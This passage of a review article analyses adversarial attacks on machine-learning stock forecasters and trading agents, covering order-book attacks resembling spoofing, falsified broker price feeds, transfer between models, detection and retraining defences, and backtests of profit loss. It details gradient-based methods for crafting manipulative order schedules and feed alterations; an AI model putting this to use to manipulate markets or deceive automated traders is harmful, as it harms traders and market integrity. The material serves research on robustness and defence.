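| General Electric, LSTM | 35.65 | 33.01 | 20.59 | 42% | $12,580 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.15 | 37.47 | 28.98 | 15% | $53,805 |
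| Nvidia, MLP | 35.69 | 34.39 | 27.60 | 23% | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.11 | 35.88 | 35.56 | 4% | $5,327 |

The attack cut the Ford MLP's accuracy by 29.34 points. A successful attack needed about $24,000 on average, or roughly 2,700 Ford shares, which was 0.4 per cent of the shares in the book. Random orders with more than eighty times the capital lowered the same model's accuracy by 3.44 points, so the choice of orders matters far more than their quantity.

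Goldblum and colleagues also conclude that their models are robust to noise, but the table supports this less well. On Ford, the MLP was only 3.23 points more accurate than guessing, and random orders lowered its accuracy by 3.44 points, which left it no better than guessing. However, random orders also raised the linear Nvidia model's accuracy by 3.32 points, so changes of this size may be due to chance.

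The successful attacks put most of their shares at the edges of the book, much as a spoofer would, because shares there shift the average most. Those shares are also the least likely to trade. *Targeted Manipulation* (2025) points out that changes to a time series are usually easier to notice than changes to an image. In an example plotted by Goldblum and colleagues, however, the book looks the same before and after the attack. They did not test whether an exchange's surveillance software would detect it.

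### How much of the damage depends on hindsight

Only an attacker who knows the right answers could push accuracy down to 7.22 per cent, which is far worse than guessing. This attacker attacks the correct forecasts and leaves alone the 63 per cent that are already wrong.

Suppose an attacker without that knowledge changed 80 per cent of all the Ford MLP's forecasts, each to one of the other two answers with equal probability. About 7 per cent of forecasts would be correct and unchanged. Another 25 per cent would go from wrong to right, since half of the changed wrong forecasts would land on the correct answer. Accuracy would therefore be about 33 per cent, the same as guessing, and the victim would lose 3 points of accuracy rather than 29.

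The correct forecast might depend on what the attacker does next. Goldblum and colleagues judge every forecast against the original recording, but the predictor forecasts the size-weighted average, which includes the attacker's orders. If low buy orders had pulled the average down by half a cent, cancelling them after the forecast would push it back up. A forecast of "up" that counted as an error in the experiment could then be correct.

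Having a copy of the model is more plausible than knowing the future. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), a study of energy forecasting, considers white-box attacks possible when the model is public or the attacker is an insider. It assumes that even a white-box attacker does not know the true future values. In the second half of their paper, Goldblum and colleagues remove both advantages and have the attacker use orders prepared in advance.

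### Why the attack did less to Nvidia

Goldblum and colleagues attribute the difference to share price. In the recordings, Nvidia cost about $180 a share and Ford about $9, and roughly a fifth as many Nvidia shares traded as Ford shares, so a single Nvidia share is a large and expensive step. The $100,000 limit allows some 11,000 Ford shares but only about 555 Nvidia shares.

The rounding rule makes this worse. If a gradient step puts as little as 0.05 of a share in each of 556 places, fewer than one in 200 of those available, the rule rounds each fraction up to a whole share and the total exceeds the limit. A search that directly tried a few whole-share orders might have done better.

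Goldblum and colleagues write that predictions for expensive, thinly traded stocks are probably more robust in general, at least for models based on the size-weighted average. But the experiment shows only that one method of attack worked poorly. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that a failed gradient attack may persuade people that a model is robust when a more sophisticated attacker could still fool it.

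### Whether the LSTM is sturdier

The same warning applies to the LSTM, which kept more of its accuracy than the MLP on every stock. Goldblum and colleagues suspect *gradient masking*, meaning that the model can be fooled but its gradient gives the attacker little help in doing so. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes how this happens in long chains of repeated computation. If each step passes on 99 per cent of an input's influence, only about 0.004 per cent is left after 1,000 steps. The gradient for an order placed early in the minute would then be close to zero, even if making that order larger would change the forecast.

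The capital and size figures are consistent with this. On Ford, a successful attack on the LSTM needed 43 per cent as much capital as one on the MLP, but its orders took up less than a quarter as much of the book over the minute. That would happen if the orders came late in the minute and so spent less time in the book.

*Obfuscated Gradients* lists several signs of masking, including black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, random searches that succeed where the gradient fails, and larger budgets that don't raise the success rate. Goldblum and colleagues rely on the first sign, having found that the LSTM was the easiest model to fool with orders prepared on other models. But those orders also took up far more of the book, so the comparison is unfair. Repeating the white-box attack with increasingly large budgets would be a better test. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* presents masking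 in these LSTMs as a fact, but Goldblum and colleagues say only that the models "seemingly" employ it.

### Using the attack as a stress test

Goldblum and colleagues also propose that firms use such attacks to examine their own models, before using them or after something has gone wrong. A backtest covers only conditions that have already occurred, while an attack searches nearby conditions for ones in which the model performs badly. The assumptions that are unrealistic for an outside attacker hold here, because a firm testing its own model on old data has the weights, the whole recording and the outcome.

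When the attack succeeds, the firm has a specific input on which a small change reverses the forecast, and can investigate why. Comparing models is also reasonable if the attack works properly on both. On Ford, the MLP was 1.9 points more accurate than the linear model on untouched data and 9.4 points less accurate under attack. But accuracy under attack can mislead on its own. A program that always answers "down" would be right about a third of the time however its inputs were changed, making it more accurate than eight of the nine attacked models in the table.

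*Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025) compares models from calm and stressed economic periods. The models predicted equally well on untouched data, but under gradient-based attack, those from stressed periods lost nearly twice as much of their ability to tell the classes apart.

A useful test may not require access to the model's weights or to future market data. In *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models*, Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues (2021) added orders of the smallest allowed size to recordings of five Helsinki stocks, at empty prices behind the best bid and ask. These orders left the mid-price and the correct answers unchanged, but the accuracy of DeepLOB, a well-known order-book network, fell from 77.3 to 51.4 per cent.

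The cause was the format of DeepLOB's input, a list of the nearest occupied prices and their sizes. A one-share order at an empty price takes a place in that list, so every price behind it moves down one and the last drops off. In an example with five prices a side, four one-share orders pushed about half of the original price levels off the list. Wu and colleagues then rearranged the data so that each position in the input always described the same distance from the mid-price. Other networks trained on this version lost almost no accuracy under the same test.

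Goldblum and colleagues' attacker could not use this trick because it could add shares only at prices already in the list. This restriction may matter a lot for an expensive stock like Nvidia, where gaps between occupied prices are more common. Suppose each of the twenty listed prices has 100 shares and the highest sell price is 15 cents above the average. One extra share at that price raises the average by less than a hundredth of a cent. But one share at an empty sell price 5 cents above the average pushes the highest price and its 100 shares off the list. That one share, costing about $180, lowers the average by about 0.8 cents, roughly a hundred times the size of the first change.

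## Experiments with attacks prepared in advance and moved to unknown models

In the second half of the paper by Goldblum and colleagues, the attacker has neither the victim's network nor any later data, so they use a surrogate model to compute one pattern of orders from old recordings, then replay it against a different model on later days. Nehemya and colleagues do much the same with falsified prices instead of orders. Both attacks are universal and targeted.

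### One pattern of orders for every minute

Goldblum and colleagues' pattern is a schedule of order sizes, each with a time within the minute and a position in the order book. The position is a number of levels from the best price, not a dollar amount, so the attacker can use the same schedule whether Ford trades at $8.90 or $9.20.

To find the schedule, they minimise the sum, over many recorded minutes, of

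$$\mathcal{L}(\text{forecast with the orders added},\ y_t) + \gamma T,$$

where $y_t$ is the target answer and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. $T$ is an optional penalty on the attack's relative size (its share of the book). Its weight, $\gamma$, was 5 in the experiments that used it.

The search begins with an empty schedule and a batch of 50 recorded minutes. For each minute, it takes five small steps towards the target answer. It averages the results, adds 1.5 times the average to the schedule, and sets any negative order sizes to zero. The schedule is finished after 200 batches. The 10,000 minutes overlap heavily, since the first hours of sixteen trading days contain only 960 separate minutes.

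Like spoofing, the finished schedules display orders that create a misleading picture of supply and demand. Goldblum and colleagues plot one schedule in which the orders alternate between the two sides of the book and produce a temporary dip in the size-weighted average. They suggest that the predictor has learned to expect prices to return to an earlier level. This explanation is tentative, because elsewhere they describe a similar pattern as faking downward momentum, which would exploit an expectation that prices will keep falling.

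A human spoofer usually tries to influence what other traders believe, whereas this pattern targets a number that one kind of program computes. The schedule also includes no cancellations, so its orders stay in the book until the recording shows a trade at their price. An attacker who could cancel orders during the minute might do better.

### How well the orders worked on other models

Goldblum and colleagues built one pattern on the linear Ford model and another on the Ford MLP, both with the size penalty, and tried each on all three models.

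| Pattern built on | Linear model fooled | MLP fooled | LSTM fooled | Relative size of the orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 9.50% | 23.75% | 31.21% | 0.9 to 1.1%, depending on the victim |
| MLP | 11.90% | 36.10% | 40.46% | 0.8% for every victim |

These rates cover only inputs that the victim model had classified correctly and that were not already in the target class. If the target is "down", changing a correct "up" prediction to "down" counts as a success, but changing it to "about the same" does not.

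Both patterns worked on models they were not built on. The LSTM, which neither pattern was built on, was the easiest to fool with both. The MLP's pattern fooled the linear model only a third as often as it fooled the MLP. It still fooled the linear model more often, and with fewer shares, than the linear model's own pattern did, so the search on the linear model cannot have found the best pattern. That search's 9.5 per cent success rate probably understates how easily a better search could fool the model.

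Small differences in the table may be due to chance. In one example where Goldblum and colleagues give counts, the pattern fooled the victim on 123 of 341 eligible inputs, or 36 per cent. With that many inputs, the standard error is about 2.6 points even if none of the minutes overlap. The LSTM's four-point lead over the MLP is therefore weak evidence, but the gap between the linear model and the two networks is too large to dismiss.

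In the same example, the size penalty cut the pattern's share of the book by about three-quarters, from 3.8 to 0.9 per cent. The pattern fooled the victim on 157 inputs without the penalty and on about a fifth fewer with it. Goldblum and colleagues give no dollar figures for these universal attacks.

The attacker also has less control than a rate of 36 per cent suggests. The MLP was right about 37 per cent of the time. If its correct answers were spread evenly over the three classes, about 24 per cent of all minutes were eligible, and the attack fooled the model in about 9 per cent of all minutes. The attack presumably also changed some forecasts that were already wrong, which would help an attacker who only wants a "down" forecast, but the published rate doesn't count them.

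The table also lacks a comparison with random orders of the same size. Random orders barely reduced accuracy in the earlier experiment, but they may still have changed many of the model's answers, since this hardly affects accuracy when a model is only slightly better than guessing.

The surrogate and the victim forecast the same stock, learned from the same sixteen days, and took the same 6,000 averages as input. *GENADA* (2026), which presents a method for attacking time-series models, advises attackers to train the surrogate on the victim's training set and, ideally, to copy its architecture and settings. Goldblum and colleagues' attacker had the victim's training data, but the surrogate differed from the victim in its architecture and training settings. Transfer between architectures is unsurprising. *When AI Meets Wall Street* traces it to the earliest work on adversarial examples, which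 also found transfer between independently trained models.

### Three ways to falsify a price feed

Nehemya and colleagues consider three attackers, all of whom can rewrite the one-minute price records before they reach the victim:

- An intruder intercepts the data that a broker sends to one client and alters it on the way.
- A dishonest broker alters the data for personal gain.
- A compromised broker passes on data that an intruder has altered, without knowing it.

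The intruder on one client's connection affects only that client, while false data from a broker can reach every program that uses the broker's feed. All three attackers keep their changes small because they expect the victim to filter out obvious errors and expect regulators to watch the market.

The pattern must not change forecasts that already match the target, so Nehemya and colleagues build it using equal numbers of examples from each class.

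Their algorithm needs a set of past price windows, a target answer and a model to attack. The attacker also sets a minimum success rate $\delta$, a maximum size $\epsilon$ and a maximum number of rounds. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with a pattern of zeros and divide the windows into batches.
2. Add the pattern to every window in a batch. If the model gives the target answer for at least a share $\delta$ of them, go on to the next batch.
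3. Otherwise, use the model's gradient to look for the smallest extra change that would bring the batch up to $\delta$.
4. Add this change to the pattern. If the pattern is now larger than $\epsilon$, shrink it to that size.
5. After the last batch, test the pattern on all the windows together. Stop if it reaches $\delta$, and otherwise begin another round.

An attacker who runs out of rounds has to accept a lower success rate or a larger change. The limit $\epsilon$ applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the pattern can include a few larger changes if the rest are small.

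### Six weeks of test data

Nehemya and colleagues used prices of companies in the S&P 500 index. They trained their predictors on data from 11 September 2017 to 1 January 2018. They built the patterns from only 120 windows, 40 from each of the next three trading days. The test data covered the six weeks from 5 January to 15 February 2018. For each week, they picked 100 windows that came before a price increase and 100 that came before a decrease.

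Each window held 25 one-minute records, which the system condensed into the 17 numbers described earlier. Three networks used those numbers to forecast the direction of the price over the next five minutes. They were a plain network with five hidden layers, a convolutional network (which looks for local patterns in a sequence), and a recurrent network with two LSTM layers. Their accuracy on the test data ranged from 65.6 to 68.3 per cent.

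In the white-box test, Nehemya and colleagues built a separate pattern of changes for each network and each of five stocks: Google, Amazon, BlackRock, IBM and Apple. Every pattern was meant to make the network predict "increase", and the changes averaged about 0.02 per cent of the share price. Under attack, the networks predicted "increase" more than 92 per cent of the time on average. Random changes of the same size moved that rate by no more than 2 percentage points on average.

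The attack was strongest in the first week and then slowly weakened, as expected of a pattern built from early January's prices. The fifth week, 2 to 8 February, broke this trend with the attack's worst result. The market fell sharply several times that week, and Nehemya and colleagues suggest that a pattern built in normal conditions was less able to make falling prices look like the start of a rise. The attack did better in the sixth week, so the pattern's age alone does not explain the dip. An attacker using an old pattern might therefore lose control when the market is most turbulent.

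### How much of the success rate the attacker earned

The 92 per cent includes forecasts that were already "increase" before the attack. Since half the test windows came before a rise, such forecasts probably made up about half of the total. A second test, on five stocks in each of three price ranges, provides a check on this estimate.

| Price group | Average price | Average change | "Increase" under attack | Untargeted rate, attack | Untargeted rate, random change |
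|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $1,100 | $0.266 | 91.35% | 41.41% | 15.64% |
| Medium | $545 | $0.152 | 89.55% | 39.58% | 15.96% |
| Low | $141 | $0.036 | 93.93% | 43.93% | 18.08% |

Nehemya and colleagues define the untargeted rate as the share of inputs that the model misclassified, but the figure they report is more likely to be the share of forecasts that changed. The models were wrong about a third of the time on untouched data, so under that definition random changes would have halved their errors, which is unlikely.

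On that reading, subtracting the attack's untargeted rate from its "increase" rate gives 49.94, 49.97 and 50.00 per cent for the three groups. Each result is the "increase" rate without the attack, if the attack turned almost no "increase" forecasts into "decrease". All three are close to 50 per cent, which suggests that this condition held. If so, the attack reversed between 79 and 88 per cent of the "decrease" forecasts, which is still a strong result.

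A victim model that predicts "increase" nine times out of ten has lost most of its ability to forecast. If the attack reversed correct and incorrect "decrease" forecasts at the same rate, accuracy in the high-priced group would drop from about 67 to 53 per cent.

The random changes matter more than Nehemya and colleagues allow. They conclude that noise has no major impact on the models because the proportion of "increase" forecasts hardly moved. But if the untargeted rate counts changed forecasts, noise of less than 4 cents on a $141 share reversed more than one forecast in six, and the reversals in each direction cancelled out. Many forecasts must therefore have been close to the boundary between the two answers, where any attack is easier.

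The pattern worked best on the cheapest group, and Nehemya and colleagues call such stocks the safer choice for an attacker. However, it worked less well on the medium group than on the expensive one. With only five stocks in each group and 4.4 points between the best and worst groups, the table is weak evidence for any effect of price.

### Moving the price pattern to another network

Nehemya and colleagues then used the pattern built on each network against the other two. The next table gives the percentage of "increase" forecasts for IBM and Apple.

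| Pattern built on | Victim | IBM | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Convolutional | 95.04 | 93.70 |
| Plain network | Recurrent | 95.00 | 93.66 |
| Convolutional | Plain network | 94.45 | 93.16 |
| Convolutional | Recurrent | 94.75 | 93.41 |
| Recurrent | Plain network | 94.25 | 93.95 |
| Recurrent | Convolutional | 95.00 | 94.62 |

The patterns' average size was 0.022 to 0.028 per cent of the share price. If the rate without them was again 50 per cent, they reversed between 86 and 90 per cent of the "decrease" forecasts on networks they were not built for.

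Nehemya and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but the attacker lacked only the victim's architecture and weights. The surrogate used the same training data and 17 features as the victim. The researchers think the shared feature code probably explains the high transfer, because it gave all three networks the same weakness.

That limit is serious for attacks on a firm with private code, but less so for attacks on hobby traders. Nehemya and colleagues argue that few trading programs are open source, so inexperienced traders may end up running similar ones. A broker's false data could then mislead many programs at once, and their trades might move the real price and draw in others. The experiments did not include trading, so this chain of events remains conjecture.

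### Why false prices worked better than orders

The gap between the two papers is smaller when their results are counted in a similar way. The best transferred order pattern fooled the LSTM on 40 per cent of eligible inputs, while the false prices reversed 86 to 90 per cent of "decrease" forecasts, a little over twice the rate. Several differences between the experiments could contribute to this gap.

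The attackers' access probably matters most. Someone who controls a feed can change any price in it, but someone who places orders can only add whole shares at listed prices, which the victim averages with everyone else's. Suppose the Ford book lists ten prices a side, one cent apart, with the size-weighted average in the middle. Extra orders making up 0.8 per cent of the recorded shares, all at the furthest price, would move the average by at most 0.075 cents. That is about 0.008 per cent of a $9 share price, a third of the change that Nehemya and colleagues' attacker made.

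A targeted attack is also harder when the predictor can give three answers instead of two. The toy predictor from the section on formal definitions gave scores with a standard deviation of 1.5, and an attacker who added 1.5 to every score turned 68 per cent of "down" forecasts into "up". If the same predictor had a middle answer, "about the same", with cut-offs that made all three answers equally common, the same push would turn 57 per cent of the forecasts that were not already "up" into "up", because some "down" forecasts would move only to the middle. In this example, the third answer lowers the attack's success rate by only 11 percentage points.

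Shared features could also play a part. Nehemya and colleagues' networks took only 17 numbers as input and were about equally accurate, so they may have learned similar rules. Goldblum and colleagues' models took 6,000 numbers and were barely more accurate than guessing, which left more room for accidental differences. But these models also shared the same features, and the MLP's pattern still fooled the linear model far less often than it fooled the MLP. Shared features therefore do not guarantee transfer and cannot alone explain why the false prices did better. Neither paper runs both attacks on the same predictor, which would separate these causes.

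### Whether thinly traded shares are easier targets

Nehemya and colleagues argue that attacks through the order book work only on stocks with low trading volume, because the book of a heavily traded stock can change completely before the attacker has finished placing orders. Goldblum and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Nvidia, which was expensive and less traded, was so hard to attack that they left it out of the universal experiments and concentrated on Ford and General Electric.

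The two claims concern different obstacles. Nehemya and colleagues worry about delay, which they discuss but did not test. Goldblum and colleagues' attacker adds orders to recorded market data with no delay, so success on a busy stock like Ford does not answer that objection. Their prepared schedule does reduce the problem, since the attacker has nothing left to compute and places each order relative to the current best price. But the attacker still has to follow that price and get the orders into the book on time, on a schedule divided into hundredths of a second.

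Nvidia was difficult to attack because its order sizes were coarse, not because of delay. It had a high price and a low volume, and three stocks are too few to tell which mattered more. A cheap share that rarely trades might avoid problems with both order size and delay, but neither paper tested one, and an attacker would also have to find an automated trader that trades it.

### Forecasts made from overlapping data

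A live system makes successive forecasts from mostly overlapping data. If Nehemya and colleagues' predictor ran every minute, the record for 10:20 would be the last of 25 in one forecast, the second-last in the next, and so on. The pattern contains a different change for each position, but the attacker can send the 10:20 record only once. An attacker who repeated a 25-minute pattern all day would line it up correctly for one forecast in 25. The other forecasts would use data containing the end of one pattern followed by the start of the next.

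Both papers avoid the problem by testing each window separately. Goldblum and colleagues' orders have the same problem, because a schedule that begins at 10:00:00 lines up with only one of the one-minute windows that follow. An attacker would need to know when the victim makes the forecasts that matter, or find a pattern that works at any alignment. A steadily growing error would have the same slope in every window, but it could not continue for long. At 0.001 per cent a minute, the price of a $141 share would be wrong by about 55 cents by the end of a 390-minute trading day.

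Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much this restriction can weaken an attack. They attacked networks that forecast electricity data and road traffic from the previous 96 readings, and allowed each reading to change by up to 10 per cent. In one white-box test on traffic data, established gradient attacks raised the squared error by 60 to 105 per cent when they could alter the same reading differently in each window that contained it. When each reading had to keep the same altered value in every window, these attacks raised the error by only 1 to 4 per cent.

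Part of the drop comes from how Su and colleagues set up the comparison. To make the older attacks obey the rule, they picked one of the conflicting changes for each reading at random. Their own method instead adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain a reading, and it raised the error by 15.5 per cent.

When they moved these consistent changes to networks with other architectures, the average increase was 2.1 per cent on traffic data and 6.5 and 8.0 per cent on the two electricity datasets. One transferred attack made a traffic forecast more accurate. The attacks also had an advantage, because the method uses later readings and the true outcomes. The percentages do not translate directly into reversed price forecasts, because a tiny error can reverse a forecast that is close to zero. But they suggest that transfer rates measured on separate windows, like those in both trading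 papers, may overstate how well attacks would transfer in live use.

*Targeted Manipulation* comes closer to a running system on market data. Its attacker alters the daily price series of S&P 500 companies, and the program then recalculates moving averages and other features from them. The victim, a network called N-HiTS, forecasts the next 20 days from the previous 100, and the attack roughly doubled the slope of its forecasts. However, the attacker had full access to this network, and the paper did not test the altered prices on any other network. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues' live attack on electricity forecasts has the same limitation, because it calculates each change from the victim's gradients.

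### Victims with different features or new weights

Firms choose their own features, and a pattern made for one set may have no effect on another. Wu and colleagues provide some evidence on this from an experiment in which they added minimum-size orders to Helsinki order books. They added the orders by one fixed rule, so the attack was universal, although they did not optimise it against any particular model. Besides the DeepLOB network, they tested three simpler models, each with three input formats. The first format lists the nearest occupied prices, the second gives the number of shares at fixed distances from the mid-price, and the third gives a running total of those shares, counted outwards from the mid-price. The third format was just as robust as the second. The next table compares the first two, giving accuracy in per cent before and after the extra orders.

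| Model | Price list, before | Price list, after | Fixed distances, before | Fixed distances, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 52.98 | 49.40 | 59.57 | 59.57 |
| MLP | 60.14 | 50.26 | 69.52 | 69.53 |
| LSTM | 70.74 | 57.79 | 75.15 | 75.15 |

The same orders hurt every architecture when the input was the price list, but none of them when the input was fixed distances. In this experiment, a shared input format mattered more for transfer than a shared architecture. An outsider who guesses the wrong features can therefore fail completely. Fixed distances may still be unsafe, because an attacker who knew that the victim used them could design different orders.

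Wu and colleagues also trained each model five times from different random starting points and reported the averages, so the damage to the price-list models did not depend on one particular set of weights. Orders that exploit a flaw in the input format should work across training runs, while a pattern fitted to one network's gradients is more likely to fail when the weights change.

Neither Goldblum and colleagues nor Nehemya and colleagues retrained the victim model after building the attack, although a trading firm might retrain its models often. The best recent evidence on retraining comes from malware detection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers releasing one version of a detector while secretly using a retrained one. Attacks built on the public version still worked on a model trained from a different random start, but less often. The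 paper also describes how an attacker can compensate by training several surrogates and looking for a change that fools all of them. Both trading studies built each pattern on a single surrogate, so they may understate what an attacker with several could do.

Results from a single surrogate also depend on chance. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates with the same architecture, training data and attack settings but different random starting weights, and found that attacks built on them transferred at noticeably different rates. An attacker who cannot query the victim cannot directly tell which surrogate is better. The transfer tables in both trading papers give single figures, so they do not show how much the results would vary between surrogates.

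Retraining also changes more than a model's weights. The new model will have learned from newer prices, and the firm may have added or removed features. Researchers could test this on market data by building a pattern in January, retraining the victim each week and replaying the pattern until it stopped working. Over the six weeks that Nehemya and colleagues studied, prices changed but the networks stayed the same.

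### Defences against a prepared pattern

Nehemya and colleagues tried two defences and discussed a third. They gave the defender a large and admittedly unrealistic advantage by assuming that the defender knows the attacker's exact pattern, the data used to build it and the proportion of altered inputs, and that the attacker cannot adapt.

The first defence was a detector that screens inputs before the predictor uses them. Two versions were trained on data in which one window in ten carried the pattern. The simpler one, which compares each input with the most similar known examples, failed to find the altered windows. The other, a neural network, found more of them but raised many false alarms. Both became less accurate as the weeks passed, so a firm would have to keep retraining them. A detector also takes time to run, which a high-frequency trader may not have.

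False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. If a detector catches 80 per cent of altered windows and wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean ones, it will raise 260 alarms when 100 windows in 1,000 are altered, and 80 of those alarms will be correct. When only 10 are altered, it will raise 206 alarms, of which 8 will be correct. A firm that stopped trading at every alarm would then sit out about a fifth of the day to avoid 8 altered windows. *Targeted Manipulation* also reports poor detection. Its attack reduced a four-layer network's accuracy at telling real from altered prices to 57 per cent.

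The other defence Nehemya and colleagues tested was adversarial retraining, which means adding altered examples with their original labels to the training data and training the predictor again. When 40 per cent of the retraining data carried the pattern, the share of "increase" forecasts under attack fell from more than 90 to around 70 per cent, so the attack still worked on many inputs. Accuracy on untouched data also fell, from almost 70 to just under 60 per cent, which removed about half the predictor's advantage over guessing. They conclude that the method is unsuitable for trading.

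The retrained model was tested only against the old pattern, so even this partial protection may be an overestimate. An attacker could build a new pattern on a surrogate retrained in the same way, and this might even help the attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which does not use market data, suggests that changes built on adversarially trained models can transfer more widely. However, Nehemya and colleagues tried only one simple form of retraining, so their results are limited evidence against retraining for trading models in general.

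Their third proposal is to buy the same data from several brokers and discard records that disagree. This looks like the most promising defence against false prices because it doesn't need a model of normal market behaviour. A change of 3.6 cents on a $141 share is more than three one-cent price steps. Two brokers that report the same trades and start each minute at the same instant should rarely differ by that much. A universal pattern would also be easier to recognise, because it would leave the same series of differences each time the attacker used it.

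Nehemya and colleagues point out that the extra subscriptions may cost an individual trader too much, and that technical faults and timing differences also produce mismatches. Regulators have more time and could compare many brokers' records after an unusual event. However, comparing brokers' data would not stop an attack made with orders, because those orders are really in the book and every honest broker would report the same misleading data.

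## Backtests that follow a corrupted price feed through to profit and loss

A false price costs the victim money only if it changes a trade and the new trade does worse than the original would have done. Few researchers have traced an attack through to its effect on profit and loss. Apruzzese and Rizvani searched more than 7,000 papers from leading venues, plus 390 others, and found only five on attacks specific to learned trading systems. Those five mostly measured the effect on the model and ignored the rest of the system.

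Researchers usually use a backtest, which runs a trading system on recorded prices and adds up what it would have earned. They run it once with true data and once with false data, then compare the final balances. The false data affect only the system's decisions, and its trades still take place at the recorded market prices.

### When a flipped forecast changes a trade

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, describe a typical rule for turning a forecast into a trade. The system forecasts tomorrow's price, $\hat{P}$, and compares it with today's price, $P$:

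$$\Delta = \frac{\hat{P} - P}{P}.$$

It buys if $\Delta$ is above a threshold $\tau$, sells short if $\Delta$ is below $-\tau$, and otherwise holds cash. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 per cent, the stock costs $100 and the system puts $10,000 into each trade. An attacker has altered some earlier prices but not today's, so the forecast is wrong. The stock then rises to $101.

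| Day | Forecast | $\Delta$ | Trade | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal, no attack | $100.30 | +0.3% | None | $0 |
| Weak signal, attacked | $99.80 | −0.2% | None | $0 |
| Strong signal, no attack | $100.60 | +0.6% | Buy | $100 |
| Strong signal, attacked | $99.80 | −0.2% | None | $0 |
| Strong signal, attacked harder | $99.40 | −0.6% | Sell short | −$100 |

On the weak-signal day, the attack flips the forecast from "up" to "down" and changes nothing else. On the strong-signal day, the same false forecast costs the victim $100 of profit. If the stock had fallen to $99 instead, the false forecast would have saved the victim $100.

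An attack can also change a trade without changing the forecast's direction. If the attack had lowered the strong forecast only to $100.40, the system would still have expected a rise but would not have bought. The attacker may not need to move the forecast at all. If the feed gives today's price as $99.70 and the forecast stays at $100.30, the expected rise becomes 0.6 per cent and the system buys. A study that counted only flipped forecasts would miss both cases.

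### One false price in two years

In *The Ephemeral Threat*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2025) tested roughly the weakest attacker who could still falsify a feed, the one described earlier who cannot see inside the system and can falsify only one stock's data on one day. They call such a small, one-off change an *ephemeral perturbation*.

The trading system attacked in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* used LSTM networks to forecast the next day's price for each of 38 stocks from the previous 50 days of prices. It made at most one decision per stock per day. In a simulation of about two years with uncorrupted data, it increased its starting capital by 25 per cent.

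Because this attacker has to pick a day blindly, the researchers tested each of the 666 days separately. For each one, they falsified only that day's data, ran the simulation to the end, and compared the final return with the original. They repeated this with changes of different sizes.

More than 60 per cent of the changes lowered the system's final return. In one example that Apruzzese and Rizvani plot, the false data hardly affected the forecasts but changed one trading decision, which altered all the later ones. The system still made a profit, so its owners would have had little reason to suspect anything.

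One changed trade can have lasting effects because a system has limited cash. For example, a system with $10,000 would normally spend it on stock A on Monday, but a false price makes it skip A, so it has the cash to buy stock B on Tuesday. By Friday, A has risen by 2 per cent and B has fallen by 1 per cent. The system now has $9,900 instead of $10,200, so it holds different shares and can afford only smaller trades. If B had risen by 4 per cent, the system would have had $10,400, which is $200 more than without the attack.

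If the system stores the false price and never corrects it, that price also remains among the inputs for 50 days of forecasts. A system that downloads its whole price history again each day would be exposed to it only once.

If a false price only reshuffled the later trades at random, about half of the attacked runs would end below the original and half above it. The actual share below was 60 per cent, and the contrast is stronger if some of the changes affected no trades, since those runs would end level with the original. But every run used the same price history, so the 666 days are far from independent trials.

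The researchers also chose a profitable system to attack, and its 25 per cent return over two years was probably due in part to luck. Almost any disturbance to a lucky series of trades would tend to make it less profitable. Repeating the test in other periods, or on a system that only broke even, would show how much of the effect comes from this luck.

A count of lower returns also doesn't distinguish a $1 loss from a $10,000 loss. In the researchers' later work, altering one stock's headlines for one day cut a related system's 14-month return by three to four percentage points on average, which gives a rough idea of scale.

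This attacker needs no surrogate model, no training data and no computation, which makes the threat model much more plausible than one that requires a copy of the network. However, the attacker cannot control the outcome. Nearly two in five attempts may leave the victim no worse off, and the attacker cannot tell which ones without seeing the victim's account.

### Attacks on traders that choose actions directly

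*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies* (Faghan, Piazza and colleagues, 2020) attacks two reinforcement-learning traders. Each is a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each possible action. The trader takes the action with the highest estimate, without requiring the estimate to pass a threshold first.

The simpler agent traded Russian shares using one-minute prices from 2015 and 2016. Its input was the last ten minutes of data, it could own at most one share, and it chose between buying, waiting and selling. The other agent used TensorTrade, an open-source trading framework, and hourly cryptocurrency prices from 2020. It started with $10,000 and 10 bitcoin and had 181 possible actions, which combined buying or selling with different trade sizes and exit rules.

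In both tests, the attacker sits between the market data and the agent and can interfere only with the newest record. Faghan and colleagues support this assumption with an industry review that found unencrypted connections in many trading applications.

The first attack delays the data. At each step, with a chance of 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent, the agent receives the previous record instead of the newest one. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network, and every record the agent sees is genuine, though late. Faghan and colleagues found that a one-step delay had a significant effect on the agents' rewards. An ordinary slow connection would do the same, so a firm has reason to run this test even if it doubts that anyone would attack it.

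The second attack changes the numbers in the newest record and requires full access to the network. Faghan and colleagues tried two methods:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every number by the same small amount, in whichever direction helps the attacker.
- The Carlini–Wagner method searches for the smallest change that works.

They then adjusted the results so that each record remained possible. For example, the closing price had to lie between the highest and lowest prices.

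The untargeted version is designed to make the agent take any action except its preferred one, and the targeted version to force the action the network rates worst. The next table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against the simpler agent.

| Chance of attack at each step | FGSM, untargeted | FGSM, targeted | Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | Carlini–Wagner, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 98% | 50% | 10% |
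| 10% | 95% | 94% | 42% | 7% |
| 50% | 79% | 71% | 41% | 4% |
| 100% | 66% | 50% | 41% | 3% |

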